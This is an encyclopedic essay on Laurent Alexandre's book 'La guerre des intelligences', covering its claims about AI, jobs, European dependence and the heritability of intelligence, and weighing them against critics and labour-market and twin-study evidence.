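# Laurent Alexandre's "La guerre des intelligences": artificial intelligence, school and human intelligence

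## The book, its author and its readers

*La guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences") is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) and education by the French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist Laurent Alexandre. The Paris publisher JC Lattès released it on 4 October 2017. Alexandre considers what will happen to schools, and to the people they educate, once machines can do much of the mental work that people do now. He expects that teaching will not be enough, and that societies will turn to raising human intelligence by biological or electronic means. He rewrote much of the book in 2023, after the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that converses and writes in ordinary language.

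### The author

Alexandre, born in 1960, trained as a urological surgeon but did not practise surgery for long. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Portrait d’un transhumaniste iconoclaste*, he went on to study at the political-science school Sciences Po, the business school HEC, where he took an MBA, and finally ENA, the college that trained France's senior civil servants. In 2000 he founded Doctissimo, a health website for the general public, and in 2008 he sold it to the Lagardère group for €139 million, as reported in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Laurent Alexandre, une personnalité multifacette* (2014). He received about half of the money. He bought DNAvision, a Belgian DNA-sequencing company, in 2010 and a stake in the business newspaper La Tribune in 2013. With Olivier Babeau and Dominique Calmels he also launched a think tank, Institut Sapiens (2019), whose stated purpose is to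 define the role of humans in a society that digital technology has upended.

Le Quotidien du Pharmacien calls Alexandre a neurobiologist as well as a urologist, and Yahya Bouafi, who translated one chapter of the book into Arabic, calls him a neurosurgeon and explains his approach to school partly by that background. However, the French library catalogue lists him as a urological surgeon, and Le Quotidien du Médecin mentions no neuroscience in its account of his studies. He writes about brains, genes and computing as an outsider with medical and business experience, so the strength of his claims depends on the research he cites. He has also had a financial interest in genetics through DNAvision, which offers whole-genome sequencing.

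### AI in 2017

The AI Alexandre wrote about in 2017 was far narrower than today's. It relied on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and had begun to outperform older methods in 2012. These networks could recognise a cat in a photograph, transcribe a dictated sentence or spot a tumour in a scan, but each system did only one job. Alexandre called this AI "still utterly unintelligent", as quoted by a French reviewer in a piece Worldcrunch published in English. He was impressed, however, that computers had begun to learn from examples instead of relying on programmers to write out the rules. He expected AI to compete quickly with radiologists but not yet with general practitioners, whose work is more varied. He did not expect machines to approach the versatility of the human brain before 2030.

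In 2017 Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", a paper on a new network design for processing language that later led to ChatGPT. Quaderni d'Altri Tempi, an Italian cultural magazine, dates the start of AI's "hot summer" to this paper. Politicians and businessmen had also begun to talk about AI as a matter of world power. *La guerre de l’intelligence artificielle aura-t-elle lieu ?* (Guillaume and Pajot, 2018), a paper from the French foreign ministry's planning staff, opens with two such remarks. Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would be master of the world, and Elon Musk said that the contest for AI would probably cause a third world war. Alexandre's book went on sale a month after Putin's remark.

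### The argument

Alexandre mixes forecasts, history, anecdote and advice rather than setting out a formal argument. His case can be summarized in five claims.

1. **Intelligence is the source of power and of inequality.** In the 2017 edition Alexandre calls it "the mother of all inequalities". He told Miailhe (2018), in *La géopolitique de l’IA et de la robotique*, an interview given soon after the book came out, that the manufacture of intelligence would be the source of all power.
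2. **AI makes intelligence cheap.** Human intelligence is expensive and slow to produce. The publisher's summary of 2017 has the comparison that Alexandre still used in 2023: it takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist, and a few hours to educate an AI.
3. **School cannot raise human intelligence fast enough.** Education remains the first remedy for inequality, he told Miailhe, but it "will not suffice".
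4. **Enhancement will follow.** By 2035, in the 2017 edition, people who want to keep up with machines will have to choose between "biological eugenics" and "electronic neuroaugmentation", or combine them. The first means selecting and improving embryos, the second putting implants in the brain.
5. **Countries without AI firms lose control of the outcome.** In the 2018 interview Alexandre describes France and Europe as a digital colony of the United States and, soon, of China.

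Much of this depends on IQ. An IQ score ranks a person's results on cognitive tests against those of a reference population, whose average is set at 100, so a person's IQ can fall when other people improve. Alexandre uses this in 2017 to imagine humanity dividing in two. In Luc Picard's (2018) summary, from his review *La Guerre des Intelligences*, one part would have extremely high IQs, and the other would count as mentally deficient merely by comparison and would need a special welfare benefit. In a 2023 article for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre predicts that a right to a high IQ for everyone will come to seem as obvious as equality between men and women. But because IQ is relative, everyone can have a high IQ only by the standard of some earlier population, such as today's.

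The third claim relies on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences. Heritability does not measure how far a trait can be changed. If every child in a country received exactly the same schooling, schooling would explain none of the differences between the children, and heritability would rise, although the schools might be teaching as much as ever. In both editions, Alexandre writes that DNA determines half or more of "our intelligence". This sounds like a claim about what forms each person's intelligence, and it makes school look weaker than a heritability figure alone can justify.

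His fourth claim relies on technologies he calls NBIC (nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science), which he expects to merge. In the 2023 article, education becomes a branch of medicine from 2040, and schools in 2050 use these technologies to manage brains instead of knowledge.

Even if all this is true, the step from cheap AI to enhanced brains needs two more premises, which Alexandre gives in the interview with Miailhe. The first is that competition between companies and between states makes it impossible to halt AI research. The second is that people cannot rely on work that machines do badly. The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that countries gain when each specialises in what it does comparatively best, and by the same reasoning humans might leave the data to AI and keep the tasks that call for kindness and care. Alexandre thinks this would be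 suicidal, because the machines' emotional incompetence is temporary and a humanity that had specialised in care would have no bargaining power left. A reader who rejects either premise can accept the claims about cheap AI and disappointing schools without concluding that children need higher IQs. The fifth claim is more independent, since Europe could lack large AI firms whether or not anyone ever selects an embryo for intelligence.

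### From the 2017 text to the 2023 text

The first edition has 339 pages, and JC Lattès reprinted it in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The reprints suggest steady demand, though they don't measure sales. Le Livre de Poche published a paperback of the first text in 2019, with 381 pages in a smaller format. Alexandre's *La guerre des intelligences à l'heure de ChatGPT* followed in 2023 with 473 pages, and its 2024 paperback has 538. The publisher calls the 2023 version an ["updated edition"], which understates the change. French cataloguers classed the 2017 book under teaching and the 2023 one under artificial intelligence.

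Two translations show how much was new. Bouafi's Arabic text, Alexandre's *التحول المفصلي الأول للمدرسة* (2024) ("The School's First Pivotal Transformation"), translates the seventh chapter of the 2017 edition. The corresponding chapter is listed fourteenth of twenty-two in the table of contents of the Brazilian translation, Alexandre's *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT* (2024). Seven chapters were added before it, most likely the third to the ninth, which take up nearly 150 of the Brazilian edition's roughly 350 pages and have little to do with school.

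Four of those seven attack political ecology. One is titled "Collapsological mayonnaise", after collapsology, a French current of thought that predicts the breakdown of industrial civilisation. In another, Alexandre declares green thinking archaic in the age of ChatGPT and includes a section on "a totalitarianism painted green". The other two are titled "Low-tech is death" and "2100: we are not going to roast!". In the second of these, he maintains that AI will make rising seas easy to manage. Growth and morale link these attacks to the original argument. In a section of the chapter on war, Alexandre blames the Greens for making Europe's technological lag irreversible, and in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire he writes that children cannot compete with AI if school convinces them that the world is ending.

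The 2023 edition also predicts changes to school about five years later than the 2017 edition did. In the 2017 chapter, schools start to tailor teaching to each pupil from 2020, and the choice between eugenics and implants arrives by 2035. The 2023 headings put the first transformation of school between 2025 and 2040 and the "transhumanist school" between 2040 and 2060. (Transhumanism is the view that technology should be used to extend human abilities beyond their present limits.) Yet in the 2023 chapter on classroom technology, Alexandre says that ChatGPT will bring the change forward.

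Alexandre has kept writing on these themes. European Scientist's *A conversation with Laurent Alexandre* mentions a book on whether AI will kill democracy, and he later wrote *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying") with Babeau. Discussing that book with de Pape in *Laurent Alexandre*, he accuses universities of sending the young to the slaughter and recommends self-teaching and very short courses instead.

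### Readers and critics

In December 2017 the Paris correspondent of the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *The war against artificial intelligence* (2017) that the first edition was causing "a great deal of turmoil" among the city's intellectuals. Alexandre already wrote a column in the weekly L'Express, and a talk in which he spoke of humans living for a thousand years had drawn more than a million views. The geneticist Axel Kahn complained that Alexandre produced an article in praise of transhumanism almost every week, and in April 2018 Kahn and twenty other researchers published a text in Le Monde against Alexandre's statements on the heritability of intelligence.

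Picard, an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, reviewed the book more favourably for the journal Hegel. He finds it a solid basis for thinking about how human intelligence develops, and he regards its claims about genes and IQ as supported, though in need of qualification. He considers the forecasts "probably exaggerated" but worth thinking about. He also points out that Alexandre concedes the weaknesses of IQ as a measure but still bases much of his case on it. This criticism is more serious than Picard's friendly tone suggests, because Alexandre doesn't adjust his argument to account for those weaknesses.

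The Worldcrunch reviewer thinks that Alexandre "examines and denounces, more than he shares" the transhumanist plans of Californian billionaires, while Kahn took him for their propagandist. The book supports both readings. Alexandre describes enhancement as alarming, then as unavoidable, and then as something the state ought to make available to all. In the afterword, a letter to his children, he warns them against "deadly utopias". The Worldcrunch reviewer suspects that Alexandre deliberately uses the most startling statements of transhumanist gurus to make a frightening future look inevitable. The reviewer reserves the right to doubt that it is, and adds that Alexandre sometimes seems to doubt it himself.

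His politics drew attention from late 2018, when the yellow vests, a protest movement that began over fuel taxes, were blocking French roads. In *Gilets jaunes*, an opinion piece in favour of a basic income, Fillias (2018) cites Alexandre's line that AI will "manufacture" yellow vests by destroying jobs. In 2019 Alexandre raised the subject with engineering students and linked it to "gods and useless", the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's phrase for a future split between those who master AI and those whom the economy no longer needs. Future engineers can easily hear the phrase as a compliment, but in print Alexandre rejects that future. The 2023 edition has a section headed "let us prove Harari wrong", and in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire he calls Harari's vision a political nightmare and wants everything done to prevent an aristocracy of intelligence. He adds that this will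 be hard, because no educational technology yet narrows intellectual inequality by much.

Olivier Jehin's review for Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, is the fullest review of the 2023 edition. Jehin recommends the book for the questions it raises and agrees with Alexandre that Europe is far behind in new technology. He also finds it repetitive and close to obsessive in places, and he objects that Alexandre presents biased reasoning, often based on "insufficient or inadequate data", as neutral and scientific. His examples are the book's treatment of climate change and its claim that the world has never been so safe, which Alexandre supports with estimates of the victims of witch hunts and Aztec sacrifice. Both examples lie outside the original argument about AI and school.

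In *Les hallucinations d'un transhumaniste* (2023), Nicolas Neysen, who teaches digital strategy at HEC Liège, finds the same habits in a talk that Alexandre gave to a company congress in Wavre, Belgium. He admires the delivery, which he compares to stand-up comedy, but disputes three statements. The first was that AI is more empathetic than doctors. A Californian study did find that readers preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions, but those answers ran to between 168 and 245 words and the doctors' to between 17 and 62, and nobody in the study met a patient face to face. The researchers pointed out both limits, and Alexandre left them out. The second was that IT departments will absorb human resources, and Neysen answers it with little more than the opposite prediction. He makes a stronger case against the third, that AI is green because it does a given task with less environmental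 impact. He writes that training the model GPT-3 took about 10 gigawatt-hours, the yearly electricity of more than a thousand households, and that answering the world's queries took another gigawatt-hour every day.

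## AI against human work, and the firms that own it

### The price of a trained brain

Alexandre begins his argument about work by comparing how long it takes to train a radiologist and an AI. He gives thirty years for the radiologist, a figure that makes sense only if counted from birth, and a few hours for the AI. In the *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* he describes two competing schools, an archaic craft that trains biological brains and the most powerful of industries, which trains silicon brains. In the 2023 edition of *La Guerre des Intelligences*, as quoted in Agence Europe's review, he adds that AI is becoming almost free.

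The comparison is more accurate for copying than for training. A hospital that needs a second radiologist has to find another person who has spent years in medical school, whereas a company with a working program can run it in a thousand hospitals at once. But the few hours of machine training cover only the last stage, when engineers have designed the network and radiologists have labelled the images, and it learns a narrow task from them. The thirty years of human training also produce someone who can do many other things.

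AI is also far from free for the people who use it most. OpenAI (November 2026), in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", put its median researcher's use at $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. But the threat to wages comes from the price of a finished task, which can be tiny. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in "TheoPhysEval", found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 research calculations in theoretical physics right, for under $3 each on average. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less.

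### Four kinds of job

In the seventh chapter of the 2017 edition, Alexandre sorts jobs by how much manual work and how much thinking they involve. He calls the result counter-intuitive because long study offers no protection. Software improves quickly and its cost collapses, but a robot also needs motors and joints, which get cheaper only slowly. He compares robotics to the lark pâté in an old French joke, made from one lark and one horse, with AI as the lark and mechanics as the horse. He therefore expects machines to take over radiology before the work of a nursing assistant.

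| | Little intellectual content | Much intellectual content |
|---|---|---|
| Little manual work | Accountants, office staff, basic management controllers: they disappear first, in successive waves | Radiologists, software developers: AI hits them hard by 2030 |
| Much manual work | Cleaners, maids, people who pick up leaves in parks: the price of robots protects them for perhaps twenty years | Star chefs, musicians, painters, actors, writers: they keep their place, though there are few such places |

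Some of the entries are odd. Writers do little with their hands, and they share a cell with cooks only because Alexandre thinks machines cannot match their creativity, which is a separate criterion. He also thinks that Alain Passard, the chef of the Paris restaurant L'Arpège, has a hand that no robot can copy and the IQ of a student at the elite engineering school Polytechnique, though he mentions no IQ test.

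### What has happened to the jobs

AI may be able to do the tasks in a job long before employers stop hiring people for it, as radiology shows. Alexandre wrote in 2017 that radiologists would disappear within years because machines would do their work much better. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time reading images, the task Alexandre treated as the whole profession. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans. When scans become quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them.

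Alexandre's prediction about software was more accurate. He expected AI to do low-level programming almost for free, leaving work for a small number of very able engineers who also understood fields such as law or security. "The Codebase Rewrite is Back" (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. This is close to what Alexandre expected, although a rewrite suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do.

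Office and service work so far seems to be declining gradually rather than disappearing. Revelio Labs' "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) found that call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of those who moved on from call centres went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

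The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but detected no fall in total headcount. However, "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (Head Topics, November 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak labour market is at least part of the cause.

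These findings support Alexandre's view of which work is vulnerable, but they suggest that his grid leaves out age. An employer can keep its experienced accountants and developers and stop hiring beginners. The occupation then survives, but the people Alexandre worries about most, those leaving school, find it harder to enter.

Alexandre's clearest mistake about what AI can do concerns general practitioners, whom he had thought safer than radiologists. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's "Building Medical Superintelligence" described a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests step by step. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The varied reasoning that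 Alexandre expected to protect these doctors did not protect them in this test. They may still be safer than the scores suggest, because simulated patients cannot be physically examined and do not conceal things out of embarrassment.

Alexandre later took back much of his reassurance to cleaners. In 2017 he put the price of each robot made by the American firm Boston Dynamics at more than $1 million. By 2023, in the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he expected the cost of robots to fall radically, and he named Tesla's Optimus and a robot called NEO. NEO's maker, 1X, began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and said that a human operator would steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned. Price was therefore a weaker barrier than Alexandre had supposed, and cleaners are now protected mainly because robots are still poor at cleaning.

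Creative work has turned out less safe than Alexandre expected, at least when the product is a digital file. Chudeau and Calvez (2026), in *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, a report for the French National Assembly on AI in culture and education, single out translators and dubbing actors as particularly vulnerable, and also see risks for musicians and writers. Alexandre's forecast has held up best for creative people who work with their hands, such as chefs, who face no comparable threat because their customers need physical food.

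### From 2030 to 2027

In 2017, Alexandre expected no machine as versatile as the human brain before 2030. He has since given an earlier date, but he has also changed what he is forecasting.

In the 2023 article he writes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a "verbal IQ" of 155 in April of that year, higher than 99.989% of French people. He does not name the test. The Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen had published that number in Scientific American in March 2023, in "I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered". Roivainen gave ChatGPT five verbal parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test: vocabulary, similarities between concepts, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. ChatGPT could not take the parts that require eyes and hands. It also failed to answer when Roivainen asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children.

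People who know many words also tend to reason well, so psychologists can infer general ability from a large vocabulary. A program that has processed much of the internet can know many words without the other abilities that usually come with them, so its score of 155 does not mean what a person's would. Alexandre also says that ChatGPT's IQ is rising by three points a month. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 8,000 scores 155 or more, and about one person on Earth would reach 195. At three points a month, the model would have passed 195 in mid-2024 and reached 284 by November 2026, a score no test could measure because nobody scores high enough to set the standard.

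Alexandre then told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire in an interview that AI would overtake the human brain in "a thousand to two thousand days maximum". He mentions Google's Gemini, released in December 2023, so the thousand days would end in September 2026 at the earliest, and the two thousand in mid-2029 at the earliest. In an interview in November 2026, he said that AI should surpass the intelligence of almost all humans in 2027. He pointed to mathematics, where researchers had found AI solving problems they thought it never would. The example is sound, since "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks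 every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

Alexandre never says what would show that AI had surpassed almost everyone's intelligence, which is a different achievement from matching the brain's versatility or scoring well on a vocabulary test. AI could outdo nearly all mathematicians in 2027 and still clean a hotel room worse than an untrained teenager. Even so, he was right to shorten his estimate. Progress since 2017 has been much faster than the first edition suggests, and many researchers have also brought their forecasts forward.

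He was less careful in November 2026, when he said that AI's great weakness of making things up was disappearing. That month Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the same firm had measured 4% for one of Google's Gemini 4 models, so the weakness varies widely between models.

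In the same interview, Alexandre said that AI should not improve itself without control or make decisions without human authorisation. This fits awkwardly with his older view that competition between companies and states makes AI research impossible to halt. A limit on self-improvement is narrower than a halt, but all the rivals would still have to accept it, and he does not explain how to persuade them.

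### The quarrel with Luc Julia

The best-known French opponent of this outlook is Luc Julia, an engineer who worked on the technology behind Apple's voice assistant Siri and is now chief scientist of the carmaker Renault. His 2019 book is called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial Intelligence Does Not Exist"). Julia argues that these systems apply rules and data that people have given them and invent nothing. A machine needs a vast number of pictures to learn to recognise a cat, which a child can do after a couple of examples. A tool can also outperform people without being intelligent, as a hammer does when it drives nails better than a fist. Julia would keep the abbreviation AI but have it stand for "augmented intelligence", meaning a set of tools, each good at one thing, that people control and are responsible for.

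Julia and Alexandre both gave evidence to the National Assembly inquiry that produced Chudeau and Calvez's report. According to the witness list, Julia appeared near the start and Alexandre later, on a panel with his co-author Olivier Babeau and the former education minister Luc Ferry. The website Mind Map IA dates that panel to 7 April 2026 and summarises a clip of it that circulated on X. According to the summary, Alexandre told the members of parliament to "stop the denial", and said that AI already surpassed experts at several intellectual tasks, most visibly programming, and that Julia was too reassuring about what it could do. The summary is anonymous and second-hand, so it is a better guide to his general argument than to his exact words.

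Alexandre is more accurate than Julia about what AI can do. Julia has often cited a Hong Kong finding that ChatGPT was right about 64% of the time. The figure matches a 2023 paper by Yejin Bang and colleagues, who measured an average accuracy of 63.41% across ten kinds of reasoning, but the model they tested is now several generations old. The description of AI as a tool that does one thing well also fits the systems of 2017 much better than those of 2026, which write software, diagnose simulated patients and prove theorems.

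Alexandre and Julia disagree less about the nature of AI than their quarrel suggests. In 2017 Alexandre called AI "utterly unintelligent" and still predicted that it would take people's jobs. A machine can do that without being intelligent in Julia's sense, as the mechanical loom did. So even if Julia is right that "intelligence" is the wrong word, he may be wrong to find that comforting. His stronger point is that if AI is a tool, the people who build and use it are responsible for its effects. Alexandre's talk of an unstoppable force tends to excuse them.

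### Data, firms and the European "colony"

Alexandre bases his geopolitical claim on a feedback loop. People's searches and photographs on free services become training data, which improve the AI, and better AI attracts more users. In the 2023 edition he calls consumers "AI's useful idiots" and credits the digital giants' "overwhelming superiority" to their millions of visitors. He meant GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) and their Chinese counterparts, BATX (Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi). Europe has no such companies and therefore, he argues, no databases large enough to train an AI. In a 2017 passage quoted by Worldcrunch, he contrasted these companies with Europe's regulators, writing "They have the GAFA" and "We have the CNIL", the French data protection authority. By 2023 he was describing Europe as the main course at the negotiating table, no longer a participant.

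The firms with the most users have not all come to lead in AI, which suggests that users' data is not decisive. Google is among the leaders in late 2026. But in "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score yet on its index of AI capabilities, and later that month it found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. Neither company belongs to GAFA, and neither had a search engine or a social network when it started. Apple and Facebook, with their billions of users, have not produced a model at that level.

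The newcomers could do without such users because much of the text they needed was available to anyone. Chudeau and Calvez consider it established that AI suppliers trained their systems on a great many books, songs and other works, and they call this massive looting. A firm in Paris could have collected the same material, so a shortage of data cannot explain why so few did. Money, computing power and a small number of very skilled researchers explain more. User data may matter more from now on, since chatbot makers can learn from conversations where their models fail. But OpenAI had a good model first and won its users with it, whereas in Alexandre's account the users come first.

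Alexandre's argument about ownership is better supported. The 2023 edition already adds OpenAI and its partner Microsoft to the list of the powerful, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. The older technology giants supply much of the capital and many of the data centres even where they do not build the best model, and a European customer of Anthropic still depends on American companies.

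China's AI industry has also grown beyond the BATX. Alibaba makes strong models, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company that drew the most attention in 2025, grew out of an investment fund. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese, and they trail the American leaders by some months. This makes Europe less dependent, because a hospital in Lyon can run such a model on its own computers and no one in Beijing can switch it off, though the hospital cannot be sure of getting the next model. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" reported that technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt.

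France does have one notable AI developer, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former Google and Facebook researchers. Alexandre told the Revue Politique et Parlementaire that it showed the country's potential. In May 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records that the chair, Isabelle Rauch, opened by calling the company an exception in generative AI. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that the inquiry went on to describe France as "vassalised", a term close to Alexandre's "digital colony".

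The members of parliament and Alexandre differ over the cause. He calls the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, an immense gift to American firms because it restricts their European rivals. The inquiry calls a European proposal to loosen digital rules "an enormous gift" because it would make it easier for American firms to train AI on Europeans' personal data. Judging by Alexandre's own figures, regulation does not seem to be the main problem. He says that France spends 2.2% of its national income on research and development and South Korea 5%, and that Google pays young AI specialists at least ten times the €3,500 a month they earn in French public research. OpenAI and Google were already well ahead when the AI Act took effect in 2024.

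"Colony" also overstates Europe's dependence, because American and Chinese ambitions in AI depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

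## Why the book calls school obsolete

Alexandre doubts that better education can work as a response if machines take over much of the work people do at desks. He thinks school prepares children for the wrong jobs, which a ministry could correct by changing the curriculum. But he also thinks school can do little to raise intelligence, even if it is reformed, because biology determines most of a person's intelligence before birth.

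### Genes against Bourdieu

In his review of *La Guerre des Intelligences*, Picard quotes the bluntest version of this claim from the 2017 edition: school is an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth". In the 2023 article for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Alexandre adds that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was completely wrong. Bourdieu attributed unequal school results mainly to family culture, arguing that middle-class children arrive already knowing the codes that teachers reward. Alexandre writes that these children read well because they inherited good genes, and that the books on their parents' shelves have little to do with it. He attributes 64% of the differences in reading ability to genetics.

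The 2017 edition relies on evidence from *Strong genetic influence on a UK nationwide test of educational achievement* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2013), which compared the exam results of British twins. The 2023 article cites *Blueprint* (2018), a popular book by the geneticist Robert Plomin, who also worked on the twin study.

Identical twins share all their DNA, and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that differs between people. Both kinds usually share a home and a school, so if identical twins get more similar results, genes are the likely reason. Shakeshaft and colleagues collected the results of 11,117 twins in the GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales take at 16. The sample included both twins in 5,474 pairs. The correlation between twins' average grades was 0.88 for identical pairs and 0.62 for fraternal pairs of the same sex. Doubling the difference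 gives a heritability of 52%. Subtracting that from 0.88 leaves 36% for the environment the twins shared, such as home, neighbourhood and school. The remaining 12% reflects experiences that only one twin had and measurement error. Heritability was higher in the compulsory subjects taken together (58%) and lower in the humanities (42%).

These figures support Alexandre less than he suggests. The shared environment accounts for 36% of the differences, which is not negligible. Exam grades also depend on more than intelligence. *Pleiotropy across academic subjects at the end of compulsory education* reports that GCSE grades remained highly heritable after removing the part that intelligence explained.

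Alexandre's figure of at least half is a common estimate of the heritability of adult IQ, though he misreads it. De Vienne, in *L'héritabilité, un concept utile souvent dévoyé*, calls it incoherent to conclude from a heritability of 50% that genes produce half of our intelligence. He also argues that estimates for humans are too high, because relatives share surroundings as well as genes. Breeders avoid this problem by assigning plants and animals to environments at random, which nobody can do with children. Against this kind of objection, Shakeshaft and colleagues argue that studies of adopted children and studies based on DNA alone give similar results.

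They also reject Alexandre's conclusion. They write that even if heritability were 100%, schools would still be important, and the difference between going to school and not going would be enormous. Plomin writes in *Blueprint* that schools "matter, but they don't make a difference", meaning that children need schooling but that the varying quality of schools explains little of why pupils differ. Alexandre keeps the point about quality and leaves out the point that children need schooling.

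### How everyone can gain

High heritability can go with large improvements, as an invented example shows. Suppose pupils average 100 on a reading test and only two things affect their scores. Genes add or subtract 8 points, home adds or subtracts 6, and all four combinations are equally common. Genes then contribute 8² = 64 to the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ, and homes contribute 6² = 36. Heritability is 64 out of 100, Alexandre's figure for reading. Now suppose better teaching adds 15 points to every score, and a later reform also halves the effect of home.

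| Pupil | At first | With better teaching | With home mattering half as much too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable genes and home | 86 | 101 | 104 |
| Unfavourable genes, favourable home | 98 | 113 | 110 |
| Favourable genes, unfavourable home | 102 | 117 | 120 |
| Favourable genes and home | 114 | 129 | 126 |
| Heritability | 64% | 64% | 88% |

Better teaching lifts even the weakest pupils above the old average without changing heritability. When home matters less, heritability rises to 88% (64 out of 73), even though school now does more for children from unfavourable homes.

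Alexandre could answer that the 16-point gap due to genes remains after both reforms. That gap matters if pupils are competing with one another for a few good jobs, because then their rank counts. But Alexandre usually describes them as competing with machines, in which case their actual skill counts, and 15 more points for everyone would be what he wants.

Real schools seem to raise test scores in this way. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points, depending on the method. The estimate was about 1.2 points from comparing people who had scored alike on an earlier test, about 2.1 from reforms that kept pupils in school longer, and about 5.2 from comparing children born just before and just after the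 cut-off date for starting school. Nobody knows whether these gains add up over a whole school career, and they may reflect particular skills more than general ability. But even the lowest estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence is determined entirely before birth.

Some of Alexandre's own examples also involve influences on IQ that act after birth. Picard lists several from the 2017 edition, including the claims that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points and that latrines raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because they reduce the infections that harm children's brains.

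### What siblings add

Alexandre has a point against Bourdieu. Parents who like reading pass on their genes as well as their books, so a link between having many books at home and reading well cannot show that the books made the difference. For the same reason, though, a link between genes and reading well may partly reflect the books at home.

Comparing siblings helps to separate the two, because siblings share a home but inherit a random selection of each parent's genes. Researchers use a polygenic score, a prediction based on the combined small effects of many genetic variants. If the score predicts differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, some of its power must come from differences between families. Saskia Selzam and colleagues, including Plomin, tested this in 2019 on fraternal twins from the same British project that Shakeshaft and colleagues had used.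 For intelligence and school achievement, the scores predicted differences between families about 60% better than differences within them, and the gap disappeared after the researchers accounted for the families' social and economic status. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) built a score for years of education from the DNA of three million people. It accounted for 12 to 16% of the differences in education, and roughly half of its association with education remained after they allowed for the parents' own scores. Genes matter, but part of the scores' predictive power comes from family background, which is Bourdieu's subject.

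Alexandre also quotes the French cognitive scientist Franck Ramus, who said that the most socially deprived people are on average also the most genetically disadvantaged. A critic writing for the education website Café pédagogique traces the statement to a 2017 newspaper and calls it inept. Even if it is true, it is about averages and is not a measure of how much a child can learn. Ramus sat on the education ministry's scientific council, which suggests he thought teaching could make a real difference.

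### The missing four points

The 2017 edition also claims that average French IQ has fallen by four points, which Picard's summary dates to between 1990 and 2009. The claim probably comes from a 2015 paper by Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn, which Thompson (2015) quotes on his blog. Dutton and Lynn compared the results of 79 people aged 30 to 63 who had taken two versions of the same intelligence test, one with norms from 1999 and the other with norms from 2008–9. They calculated a fall of 3.8 points in about ten years.

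Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) reanalysed the data in *No negative Flynn effect in France*. (The Flynn effect is the long rise in average test scores during the twentieth century.) They found a decline only in the parts of the test that depend heavily on cultural knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information, and they found the same pattern in a newer sample. Some of the old questions had become harder because the culture had changed. For example, when schools stop teaching a once-famous writer, more people get a question about that writer wrong, even though their reasoning is no worse. Gonthier and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a fall in French intelligence. Even a real fall would have been a problem for Alexandre's argument, since a population's genes normally change far too slowly to lower its average score by four points in a decade.

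### Twelve pupils in a class

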